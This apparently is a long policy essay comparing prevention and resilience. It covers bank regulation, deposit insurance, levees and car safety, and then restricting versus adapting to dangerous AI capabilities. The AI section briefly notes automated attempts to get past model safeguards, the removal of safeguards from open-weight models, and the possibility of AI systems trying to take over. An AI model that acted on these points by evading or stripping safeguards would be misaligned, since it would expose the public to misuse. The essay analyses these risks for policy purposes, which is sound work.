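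Resolution means winding up or restructuring a failed bank without closing its essential services. Suppose Bank A's debt consists of 85 in deposits and 10 in bonds. After the loss of 6, the authorities wipe out the shareholders, write off 1 of the 10 in bonds and convert another 5 into new equity. The bank can open on Monday with its deposits intact and the same equity as before, and taxpayers have paid nothing. Large banks must now issue enough bonds that can be written off or converted in this way, and write plans for their own failure.

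| Measure | How it lowers the probability of a crisis | How it lowers the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Fewer banks become insolvent | Surviving banks can lend more |
| Liquidity | Fewer runs and forced sales | More time to arrange help |
| Stress tests | Weak banks raise capital early | Investors learn which banks are sound |
| Resolution plans | One failure is less likely to bring down other banks | Payments and deposits keep working |

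### Does more capital prevent crises?

The Basel Committee, which writes the standards, estimated in 2010 that raising capital from 7 to 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets would lower the yearly probability of a crisis from 4.6 to 3 per cent. Going from 10 to 11 per cent would lower it from about 1.4 to 1 per cent. The median crisis in the studies the Committee surveyed cost 63 per cent of a year's GDP in lost output, so the first step would save an average of about 1 per cent of GDP a year and the second about 0.25 per cent. The Committee estimated that each step would make loans more expensive and so lower GDP by only about 0.09 per cent.

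The figure of 63 per cent may be too high. *Cost-benefit Analysis of Leaning against the Wind* points out that some of the research behind it concerns crises from before deposit insurance, and that expectations of slow growth can cause a banking crisis as well as result from one. Even at half that figure, the second step would still be worth taking.

Historical evidence seems to contradict the claim that bank capital lowers the probability of a crisis at all. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) uses the balance sheets of banking systems in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. Average capital fell from around 30 per cent of assets to less than 10 per cent after the Second World War. The paper found no sign that higher capital went with a lower risk of crisis. If anything, the risk was slightly higher. The capital of the largest banks did not predict crises any better,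 and nor did the capital of the weakest banks in Italy between 1890 and 1973.

Each warning sign was scored on how well it separated the years before a crisis from other years, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the postwar period, knowing only the country gave a score of 0.60. Adding credit growth raised it to 0.75, and then adding capital made no difference.

Jordà and colleagues call credit growth by far the best single indicator of crises, but their figures only partly support this. After the war, the share of bank debt that did not come from deposits scored 0.83 without any information about credit. That share also rose over several decades in nearly every country, so a high value may only reflect the late twentieth century, when crises became common again. The change in the share over the previous five years added no predictive information beyond credit growth.

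The result for bank capital could have a similar explanation. In many of the 17 countries, bank capital was lowest between the 1950s and the early 1980s. For much of that time, governments tightly controlled lending and foreign capital, and banking crises were rare. Low bank capital would then coincide with few crises even if it made each bank less safe.

Riskier banking systems may also hold more capital because investors and regulators demand it. Jordà and colleagues favour this explanation. In a summary on VoxEU, they compare capital to a levee. Towns on a river have higher levees and flood more often than towns on a hill, but the levees don't cause the floods. Jordà and colleagues compared each country only with itself, which removes permanent differences between countries but not a rise in risk during a boom. Jiménez and colleagues found that banks' capital and lending both grow quickly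 in such booms.

The long-run study therefore shows that high capital is a poor sign of safety. It doesn't show what would happen if regulators required more capital from banks whose loans stayed the same. The Basel Committee's estimates address that question more directly, but some of its models assume that banks would not respond by taking more risk. Jordà and colleagues cite a study of banks' actual losses by Jihad Dagher and others at the International Monetary Fund, which found that capital of 15 to 23 per cent of risk-weighted assets would have covered the losses in past crises. Overall, more capital probably prevents some crises, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

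The evidence that capital limits the damage is stronger. Jordà and colleagues compared financial-crisis recessions that banks entered with above-average capital with those they entered with below-average capital. Five years later, GDP per person was about 5 percentage points higher where banks had started with more capital (3.5 points in the simplest comparison, and 6.4 after adjusting for growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions). In a country with an income of $50,000 per person, a 5-point gap is about $2,500 per person in the fifth year alone.

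This too is only a correlation. But it could understate the benefit of capital if riskier systems hold more of it, because that should make recoveries look slower where capital is high. Capital made no clear difference in ordinary recessions, which fits the idea that it helps by keeping banks lending after heavy losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Deposits from technology companies at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew rapidly in 2020 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Those bonds lost value when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022. By the end of the year, SVB had about $15 billion in unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its reported capital, which was still 12 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

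On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, together about 85 per cent of its deposits. Most of the money was above the limit for deposit insurance, and many of the customers knew each other.

Rising interest rates were a common cause of two problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). They reduced the value of the bonds it would have to sell in a run, and they made money scarcer for its customers, who were already drawing down their deposits. Higher capital requirements would have helped only if SVB had to count its losses on those bonds against its capital.

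The United States had exempted banks of SVB's size from the full liquidity rule in 2019. The Fed later calculated that SVB would not have met the rule, so applying it might have forced changes earlier. But the rule was designed for 30 days of withdrawals and would not have covered a run this fast. SVB was not due for its first stress test until 2024, and the Fed's scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall. Supervisors had noticed several of SVB's weaknesses but were slow to make it fix them.

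Credit Suisse was much larger, and it did have to follow the full rules. At the end of 2022 its common equity was about 14 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and it reported more liquid assets than the 30-day rule required. But years of losses and scandals had destroyed confidence in it, and its deposits fell by 138 billion francs in the last three months of that year. In March 2023, after further withdrawals, the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs.

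The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but did not use it. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that winding up the bank would have set off an international financial crisis. Regulators instead wrote off 16 billion francs of special bonds, while shareholders, who are supposed to lose everything first, got something back. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off had been unlawful, and the Swiss regulator appealed. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, concluded that the resolution plan would have been a workable alternative. A resolution plan provides much less resilience if governments are afraid to use it in a panic.

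The failures did not turn into a general crisis. American regulators guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later, and the Fed lent to other banks against the full face value of their bonds. Most banks also had far more capital than in 2008. The effects of the intervention and the extra capital are hard to separate, because the authorities stepped in before anyone could see whether the other banks would have survived without help.

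### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, Switzerland has moved to tighten its rules while the United States has loosened some of its own. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS to fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital, which would take up to $26 billion more. Credit Suisse had been weaker than its capital ratios suggested, partly because its parent company had valued its foreign subsidiaries at more than it could get for them in a crisis. UBS argued that the change would put it at a disadvantage to foreign banks.

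American regulators eased the leverage ratio for the largest banks in November 2025, effective April 2026. The change lowers the capital required at their main banking subsidiaries by more than $200 billion, but by only about $13 billion for the groups as a whole, so most of that capital has to stay within the group. Supporters say the old ratio discouraged banks from trading government bonds because it treated the bonds like risky loans. Critics answer that the capital should be in the subsidiaries because they hold the insured deposits. SVB's failure also showed that government bonds can lose a lot of value.

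The Fed has also proposed to publish its stress-test models and scenarios for comment. Banks had complained that they could neither predict nor check the results. Publication could expose errors, but it would also let every bank choose assets that do well in the same model. If the model left out a danger, as the scenarios before SVB's failure did, many banks could be exposed to it at once.

In March 2026 American regulators proposed a new version of the remaining Basel rules and a smaller surcharge for the largest banks. Together these changes would slightly reduce the capital that large banks need, whereas a 2023 proposal would have raised it by about 16 per cent. The Bank of England lowered its benchmark for British banks in December 2025, from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets, using a somewhat broader definition of capital.

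By the Basel Committee's estimates, cuts of this size make a crisis only slightly more likely, because the first few percentage points of capital prevent the most crises. But those estimates leave out most of the benefit Jordà and colleagues found, which is a faster recovery after a crisis. If that is the main benefit of capital, a regulator who looks only at the probability of a crisis will underestimate the harm from a cut.

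## How does each strategy change people's behaviour?

Deposit insurance pays people after their bank fails, so it counts as resilience if the failure is the hazard event. But it also changes how likely the bank is to fail, because it prevents runs but makes depositors less careful. Prevention has a similar side effect, since people who feel safe behind a levee build more houses there, and a flood then does more damage if the levee fails.

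### How a guarantee stops a run

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed how a run can destroy a sound bank and why a government guarantee can prevent the run at no cost. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) later gave a numerical example, which goes roughly as follows.

A hundred people each have $1 to invest. Their only investment pays back $1 after one year or $2 after two. Twenty-five people will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which 25. A bank can pool their money and promise $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two. Cautious people prefer this to investing on their own because they get more if they turn out to need the money early.

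The bank can keep its promise if only those 25 people withdraw early. The more people withdraw, the less remains for those who wait:

| People who withdraw early | Amount the bank pays them | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 |
| 79 or more | $100 (everything) | Nothing |

A depositor who can wait is better off waiting if they expect fewer than about 56 people to withdraw, and otherwise better off rushing to the bank. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Even a newspaper story that many depositors know to be false can start a run, because they may expect others to act on it.

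Now suppose the government guarantees both payments, however many people withdraw. If all 100 withdrew early, the bank would owe $128 and have only $100, so the government would have to raise the other $28 through taxes. But with the guarantee, people who can wait have no reason to withdraw early, so the run never starts and the government never collects the tax. A private insurer would need to hold large reserves to make the same promise believable.

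In this model the bank's investment carries no risk, so the bank cannot gamble with its depositors' money. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged that a real bank could do so, and thought deposit insurance would probably need bank regulation alongside it. They also warned that if banks expect the central bank to rescue them together, they will all take on interest-rate risk, the kind of risk that later brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

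### How a guarantee encourages risk

Suppose a bank has 95 in insured deposits and 5 of its owners' money. Safe loans would turn the 100 into 103. A gamble would turn it into 115 or 85 with equal probability. Ignoring interest on the deposits, the results are:

| | Safe loans | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the bank's assets | 103 | 115 | 85 | 100 |
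| Owners receive | 8 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The gamble is worse for society by 3, but the owners prefer it because the insurer bears most of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Without insurance, depositors who knew about the gamble would demand about 105 if it succeeded, to make up for getting only 85 if it failed. The owners would then average only 5 from the gamble, so they would choose the safe loans. They would also choose the safe loans if they had put in 15 of their own money, which is one argument for requiring more bank capital.

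Real depositors seem to relax in this way. *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe* (Kane and Demirguc-Kunt, 2001) describes a study of banks in 43 countries, which found that explicit insurance lowered the interest rates banks had to pay and made those rates depend less on a bank's riskiness.

The temptation to gamble is strongest when a bank has already lost its owners' money. In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations, which took insured deposits and made mortgage loans, were insolvent but still open. Their owners had nothing left to lose and would keep any winnings from a gamble. Resolving the failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

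### Does deposit insurance cause banking crises?

A guarantee can therefore make banks either safer or more dangerous, and we cannot tell from theory which effect is larger. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) examined 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. Countries with explicit deposit insurance, meaning a scheme written into law, tended to have more banking crises, after allowing for other causes. The effect was stronger where coverage was generous, where the government ran the scheme and where banks could set their own interest rates.

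The effect of deposit insurance also depended on the quality of a country's institutions, judged by such things as corruption, bureaucratic delay and contract enforcement. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt report that insurance added significantly to the risk of a crisis where institutions were weak but not where they were strong. This makes sense if good supervisors take over the monitoring that depositors give up.

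The result is weaker when countries are divided only into those with deposit insurance and those without. The researchers found that the difference between these two groups was significant at just the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. Using the same comparison, Eichengreen and Arteta found that the result did not hold up when they left out developed countries. The evidence is stronger against badly designed schemes than against deposit insurance in general.

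A more serious objection is that many countries adopted deposit insurance after their banks had run into trouble, so a fragile banking system may have led to the insurance instead of the reverse. Klüh (2005), in *Safety Net Design and Systemic Risk*, tried to correct for this by comparing countries that had adopted a scheme with countries that had not but had been about as likely to. In this comparison, explicit insurance had only a moderate effect on the risk of a crisis, and if anything lowered it. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache had also checked for reverse causation and thought it did not explain their result.

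Klüh also points out that depositors in countries without a formal scheme often expect the government to rescue them anyway, especially if their bank is large or politically connected. These studies therefore compare written promises with unwritten ones. They provide little evidence of what would happen if depositors expected no help, so a small effect does not show that moral hazard is small.

Deposit insurance can encourage banks to take more risk in calm years and make them safer in a crisis. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (2013) compares 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries before and during the 2008 crisis. From 2004 to 2006, banks in countries with generous safety nets took more risk, and those countries' banking systems were more fragile. From 2007 to 2009, banks in countries with deposit insurance were safer. Over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit, but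 three calm years and three crisis years are a short sample, and the bank runs that insurance prevented are hard to count. Good supervision reduced the harm.

### Levees and car safety

A levee is a form of prevention if the hazard event is defined as water in the streets. The geographer Gilbert White observed in the 1940s that flood protection encourages people to build on land that can still flood. Suppose a levee lowers the yearly chance of a flood from 10 to 1 per cent, and the value of the property behind it then grows from $100 million to $500 million. The expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million a year, so the levee still helps. But without the new construction the expected loss would have fallen to $1 million, and a flood now costs five times as much.

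When the Army Corps of Engineers made the case for new levees in New Orleans after a hurricane in 1965, it expected 79 per cent of the benefits to come from new development (Burby 2006). Flooding from Hurricane Katrina covered about 80 per cent of the city in 2005. Ding and colleagues (2023) found that building on American floodplains generally sped up after a levee was built, though less so in recent decades. Some of this growth is worthwhile, because people gain from using the land. It becomes a problem when they underestimate the remaining risk or expect others to pay for the damage.

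The best-known claim about roads is the economist Sam Peltzman's argument in 1975 that car safety rules had not reduced deaths. From the late 1960s American cars had to have seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features, and engineering studies suggested that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman used the trend in road deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict deaths without the rules, and found that actual deaths were no lower than predicted. Some of his data suggested that fewer people in cars had died but more pedestrians had, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

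Later studies mostly found that the rules saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some sign of riskier driving, but much too little to cancel the benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003) used data on seat belt use in each American state. They found that wearing belts lowered total deaths by less than the government had claimed, but they found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Peltzman's result depended heavily on his prediction for the years after 1965, and a modest error in that prediction could hide the whole effect of the rules.

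Drivers sometimes compensate for safer cars. In a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks than drivers without them and had about as many accidents. A driver can feel better brakes at every stop and use them to arrive sooner, whereas a padded dashboard makes no difference to an ordinary trip.

### When people take more risk, and what limits it

Hedlund (2000) reviewed the evidence on road safety and concluded that people are more likely to compensate for a protection if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to take more risk and they are free to do so. Seat belts meet these conditions only weakly, because most drivers still want to avoid a crash when wearing one. The owners of an insolvent bank meet all four, and the extra risk they take can do more harm than the protection prevents.

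Even insurance does not always make people careless. Hudson and colleagues (2017) found that households with flood insurance in Germany and the United States had taken at least as many precautions as households without it, probably because cautious people tend both to buy insurance and to take precautions. Insurance also covers only financial losses, so insured households still have reason to keep water out of their homes.

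Less self-protection can even be good, because people sometimes protect themselves at the expense of others, as a depositor does when she joins a bank run. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that guards and fences at one building may similarly send terrorists to a less protected one. They think this helps explain why the American government committed more than $250 billion over three years to support terrorism insurance, far more than it offered for natural disasters.

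Where moral hazard does harm, several kinds of rule can limit it:

| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deductibles and coverage limits | The insured person bears part of the loss | Depositors may run again |
| Premiums based on risk | Taking more risk costs more | The insurer has to be able to measure the risk |
| Liability | Whoever causes the harm pays for it | The harm may exceed what they own |
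| Supervision | An official checks the precautions | Officials may be slow, or too close to the firms |

Deductibles suit house insurance better than deposit insurance, because worried depositors can bring down a bank by withdrawing their money. Britain's deposit insurance had a deductible when the run on Northern Rock began in 2007. The scheme covered the first £2,000 of a deposit in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so someone with £20,000 in the bank could lose £1,800, enough to make it worth queuing to withdraw. The government stopped the run by guaranteeing all the bank's deposits, and Britain then dropped the deductible. A deductible large enough to make small savers watch their bank also gives them a reason to run, so supervisors have to do most of the monitoring.

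Kane and Demirguc-Kunt cite a study of forty banking crises in which unlimited guarantees raised the cost to taxpayers without speeding up the recovery. But governments probably offer these guarantees most often in the worst crises, which would make the guarantees look less useful than they are.

### Why both strategies get too little money

Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward disaster spending. They combined county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief and preparedness, allowing for lasting differences between counties. The president's party gained votes in counties that received more relief money, but not in counties that received more preparedness money. In line with this incentive, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

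They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. That figure is uncertain because a few huge disasters account for much of the damage, and because counties may receive grants just after an unusually bad year, when damage would have fallen anyway. The National Institute of Building Sciences used engineering and economic models to estimate that federal grants save $4 per dollar spent in a 2005 study, and $6 in a later one. Even the lowest of these figures suggests that the government was spending too little.

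The voters in this study rewarded relief that arrived after the damage and ignored measures the government had to pay for beforehand, which include all prevention and most resilience. They were not choosing between prevention and resilience, because relief and preparedness are both resilience if the hazard event is the storm itself.

Voters have some excuse, because successful prevention is hard to see. If a programme halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one rises from 82 to 90 per cent. Voters would probably see no disaster in that time even without the programme, so ten years without one is only weak evidence that it worked.

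To prevent the year 2000 computer problem, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less, also had few failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. But those countries may have had fewer vulnerable systems, and they could use corrections that others had paid for.

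Gailmard and Patty (2019) used a mathematical model to show that even sensible voters may refuse to reward prevention, because they cannot easily tell a necessary precaution from wasteful spending. Independent audits and published reports of near misses might help by giving voters evidence before a disaster happens.

Resilience is also difficult because it often depends on many separate organisations. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them small. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, water industry groups joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction in October. A regulator can inspect a handful of AI developers much more easily than 50,000 water systems.

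Rules for a few firms may not be easier to pass, however. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little to gain. A few developers can each hire lobbyists, while the millions of people a rule would protect may hardly know about it.

### Does resilience excuse careless AI releases?

If society gets better at coping with attacks that use AI, developers may release models with weaker safeguards. Developers meet Hedlund's conditions fairly well, because they can see the defences, they gain customers by releasing sooner, and in most countries no licensing rule stops them. Much of the harm would fall on other people. Liability would help, but only up to what the firm is worth, just as a bank's owners can lose no more than their equity.

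Prevention and resilience are substitutes in Ehrlich and Becker's model, so a society with better defences should accept some releases that it would otherwise block. Suppose defences lower the damage from an attack by 60 per cent. If developers respond by making attacks twice as likely, the expected loss still falls by 20 per cent. It would rise only if attacks became more than two and a half times as likely. Moral hazard on this scale is a reason to supervise developers rather than to neglect defences.

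The stronger objection is that defences differ between countries, while an open-weight model is available everywhere. Take a release that would do $10 billion of expected harm in rich countries and $10 billion in poor ones if neither had any defences. Suppose defences remove 80 per cent of the harm in the rich countries and 10 per cent in the poor ones:

| | Rich countries | Poor countries | Total |
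|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the release | $5 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Remaining harm | $2 billion | $9 billion | $11 billion |
| Net effect | +$3 billion | −$6 billion | −$3 billion |

A developer or government that counts only the effects in rich countries will approve this release, even though it does more harm than good overall.

Poorer countries are likely to adapt more slowly because many defences depend on institutions that take decades to build. A country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore power after a cyberattack, and one with weak hospitals will detect an outbreak later. COVID-19 vaccines also reached low-income countries late, even though the technology existed. Research on deposit insurance similarly found that the schemes did most harm where institutions were weak. Governments could copy the guarantee more easily than the bank supervision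 that made it safe.

This does not apply equally to every country or every defence. India has far more technical capacity than the Democratic Republic of Congo. Software updates and tools for detecting attacks can spread quickly once they exist, and a country with few computerised services offers fewer targets. When developers withhold a model, poorer countries also lose benefits such as medical help where doctors are scarce. Their governments may reasonably prefer a risky release to none, but developers now usually make that choice without asking them.

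Rich countries have a selfish reason to count harm abroad as well. A pathogen released in a country that cannot detect it may infect thousands of people before it reaches one that can, and by then contact tracing may be impossible.

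## Should dangerous AI capabilities be restricted, or should society adapt to them?

AI models can help people find security flaws in software and, to a disputed extent, work with dangerous pathogens. Governments can try to keep the models most useful for attacks away from terrorists and criminals, which is nonproliferation applied to AI. They can also assume that attackers will eventually get such models, and make attacks harder to carry out and less damaging. Researchers usually call this second approach adaptation or resilience, although much of it is prevention if the event to be prevented is a successful attack.

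### The case for restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that some AI capabilities favour attackers so strongly that governments have to limit who gets them. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers, they consider restriction debatable when the harm is only local, but would restrict the technology when the harm can grow into a catastrophe.

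They put AI help with biological weapons and with attacks on infrastructure in the last group. A pathogen multiplies while scientists look for a treatment. Power grids and water systems often run software with known security flaws for years, because operators cannot interrupt the service to update it or the company that wrote it has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders have to fix them all. One attack they describe would make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

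They propose three sets of controls:

| Control | What it covers | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | AI chips | Licences that record where each chip goes | Attackers need fewer chips as methods improve |
| Information security | A model's parameters | Access only for staff who need it | A developer may choose to publish them |
| AI security | What a model will do for its users | Filters, refusals, identity checks | Anyone who has the parameters can remove most safeguards |

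Compute security treats advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said. A chip could also estimate its location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from how long signals take to reach it, and shut down if a smuggler moved it abroad.

Information security is meant to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not think companies can keep out the best intelligence agencies without driving away much of their foreign staff. They also want countries to agree not to publish the parameters of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Such an agreement would not prevent leaks, but it would be easier to monitor than most arms control agreements, because anyone can see when a developer has published a model.

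For models that people use over the internet, they recommend training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who the customers are. Customer checks could let a virologist get help that an anonymous user could not. They report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards. An attacker can automate that many attempts, so the company's ability to close suspicious accounts also matters.

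The three controls can fail together, so they provide less defence in depth than they appear to. If any developer publishes an open-weight model that is good enough for an attack, the attacker no longer has to steal parameters or trick a well-guarded model. Depending on the model's size, the attacker may need only a few chips to run it.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, though she objects to restriction as a long-term answer. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching only a few companies. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

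Restricting a dangerous AI capability becomes harder as training costs fall. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If a model able to help a novice attack a power grid cost $100 million to train, and that cost fell by 90 per cent every two years, it would cost $100,000 after six years. A regulator that began by supervising a handful of companies would then have to supervise thousands of small groups.

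Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation has never faced that problem. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner presents Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to restrict access indefinitely, but in the April 2025 text of their paper they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner also supports delaying the release of dangerous capabilities. The two sides disagree mainly about where most of the effort should go and how much surveillance of chips and developers the delay justifies.

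### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Her suggestions for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery from a large attack. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, better disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

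How useful the buffer is depends on how long defences take to build. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build once a capability first appears, and attackers get the capability after 6 months. Society is then exposed for 18 months. Delaying attackers' access by another 6 months would cut the exposure to 12 months, as would forecasting the capability 6 months before it appears and starting work then. Building the defence in 12 months instead of 24 would cut the exposure to 6 months.

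A developer can forecast a dangerous capability before its models have it. Toner points to the documentation for Deep Research, a tool OpenAI released in February 2025, in which the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. In her view, the buffer for that capability had already begun.

The arithmetic also suggests the best reply to Toner. If attackers have a lasting advantage, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim for engineered pathogens, the defence is never finished and society stays exposed. Each extra month of restriction would then prevent some harm, even if defenders made no use of it. Toner concedes that adaptation might fail if the buffer is too short, if several new threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still expects more from adaptation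 than from ever tighter control. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less optimistic that society could adapt to AI systems that try to take over.

### Relying on a single chokepoint

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more political case against restriction in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government powers. They count a measure as more extraordinary if it takes effect before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking.

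They argue that restriction relies on a single chokepoint, the developers of the most capable models. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and they estimate that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to license developers, restrict open-weight models and limit who can use even company-hosted models. Each new model would bring pressure for further controls. A cheaper way to train models could then make all these controls ineffective at once, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

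Their main historical example is encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted its export, proposed built-in access for the police and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. But the loosening of these restrictions also counts against the idea that government controls always grow. And because encryption is mainly a defensive technology, Hendrycks and colleagues' rule would have allowed it to spread.

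Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that defenders have coped with superhuman hacking tools before. Fuzzers are programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into software to see what makes it crash. They have long found flaws on a scale people cannot match, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer only reports the crash, and a skilled person usually has to turn it into an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute has since found that an AI model could complete two complex simulated attacks from beginning to end.

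They acknowledge that their own proposal, resilience, has a weakness because it depends on many separate organisations, as with the American water systems. They call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. Restriction is tempting because a president can impose it alone. They want the government to get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with other technologies.

If the government is slow to act, a delay it can impose this year may do more good than a better programme it will not carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They think testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. A short delay therefore has support on all sides. The case for a longer delay depends on whether defenders would still be unprepared when the short one ended.

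### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues classify measures by where they act on a five-step path to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two steps change the capability or who has it. Adaptation takes the available AI as given and acts on the last three steps.

One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of a company that makes weapons:

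| What happens | Measures | Category | If the hazard event is the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal sends the emails | Keeping staff contact details private, credible threats of punishment | Avoidance | Prevention |
| An employee is fooled, and the criminal copies secret documents | Training, warnings about suspicious emails, a colleague's approval before opening sensitive files | Defence | Prevention |
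| A foreign state buys the documents and copies the weapon | False documents planted among the real ones | Remedy | Resilience |

If the hazard event is the theft, only remedy counts as resilience. A government could therefore reject nonproliferation and still spend most of its money on prevention. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" differently, to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting. To adapt, a society has to spot a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked.

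AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares adaptation to AI with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to safer cars, speed limits, and campaigns and laws against drink-driving. This precedent is encouraging, but cars had been common for decades before deaths began to fall. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Some of those problems might also do permanent damage before anyone corrects them.

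### How long is the buffer?

The buffer is usually measured by how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, because an attacker can run them without anyone's permission. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in 2024 at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026 Epoch put it at 4 months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

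Even these figures may be too generous. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a weaker model can often make up the difference by using more computing power on each task. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on them. A better method of combining a model's attempts also brought one very small open-weight model level with much larger ones. Such methods spread freely once published, so models already in circulation might suddenly become more dangerous, as Toner feared.

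But extra computing power costs money and needs chips, so chip controls could still limit how many attacks a group can run at once. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recommend supervising cloud computing companies as well as models. This would do little to stop someone with a few good chips at home, which is the case that worries Toner.

The buffer can also begin before a model's release, because its developer knows what the model can do and can warn defenders or give them early access.

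### What defenders did with a head start

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the best human experts at finding flaws in software. It kept the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries later joined. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for defenders.

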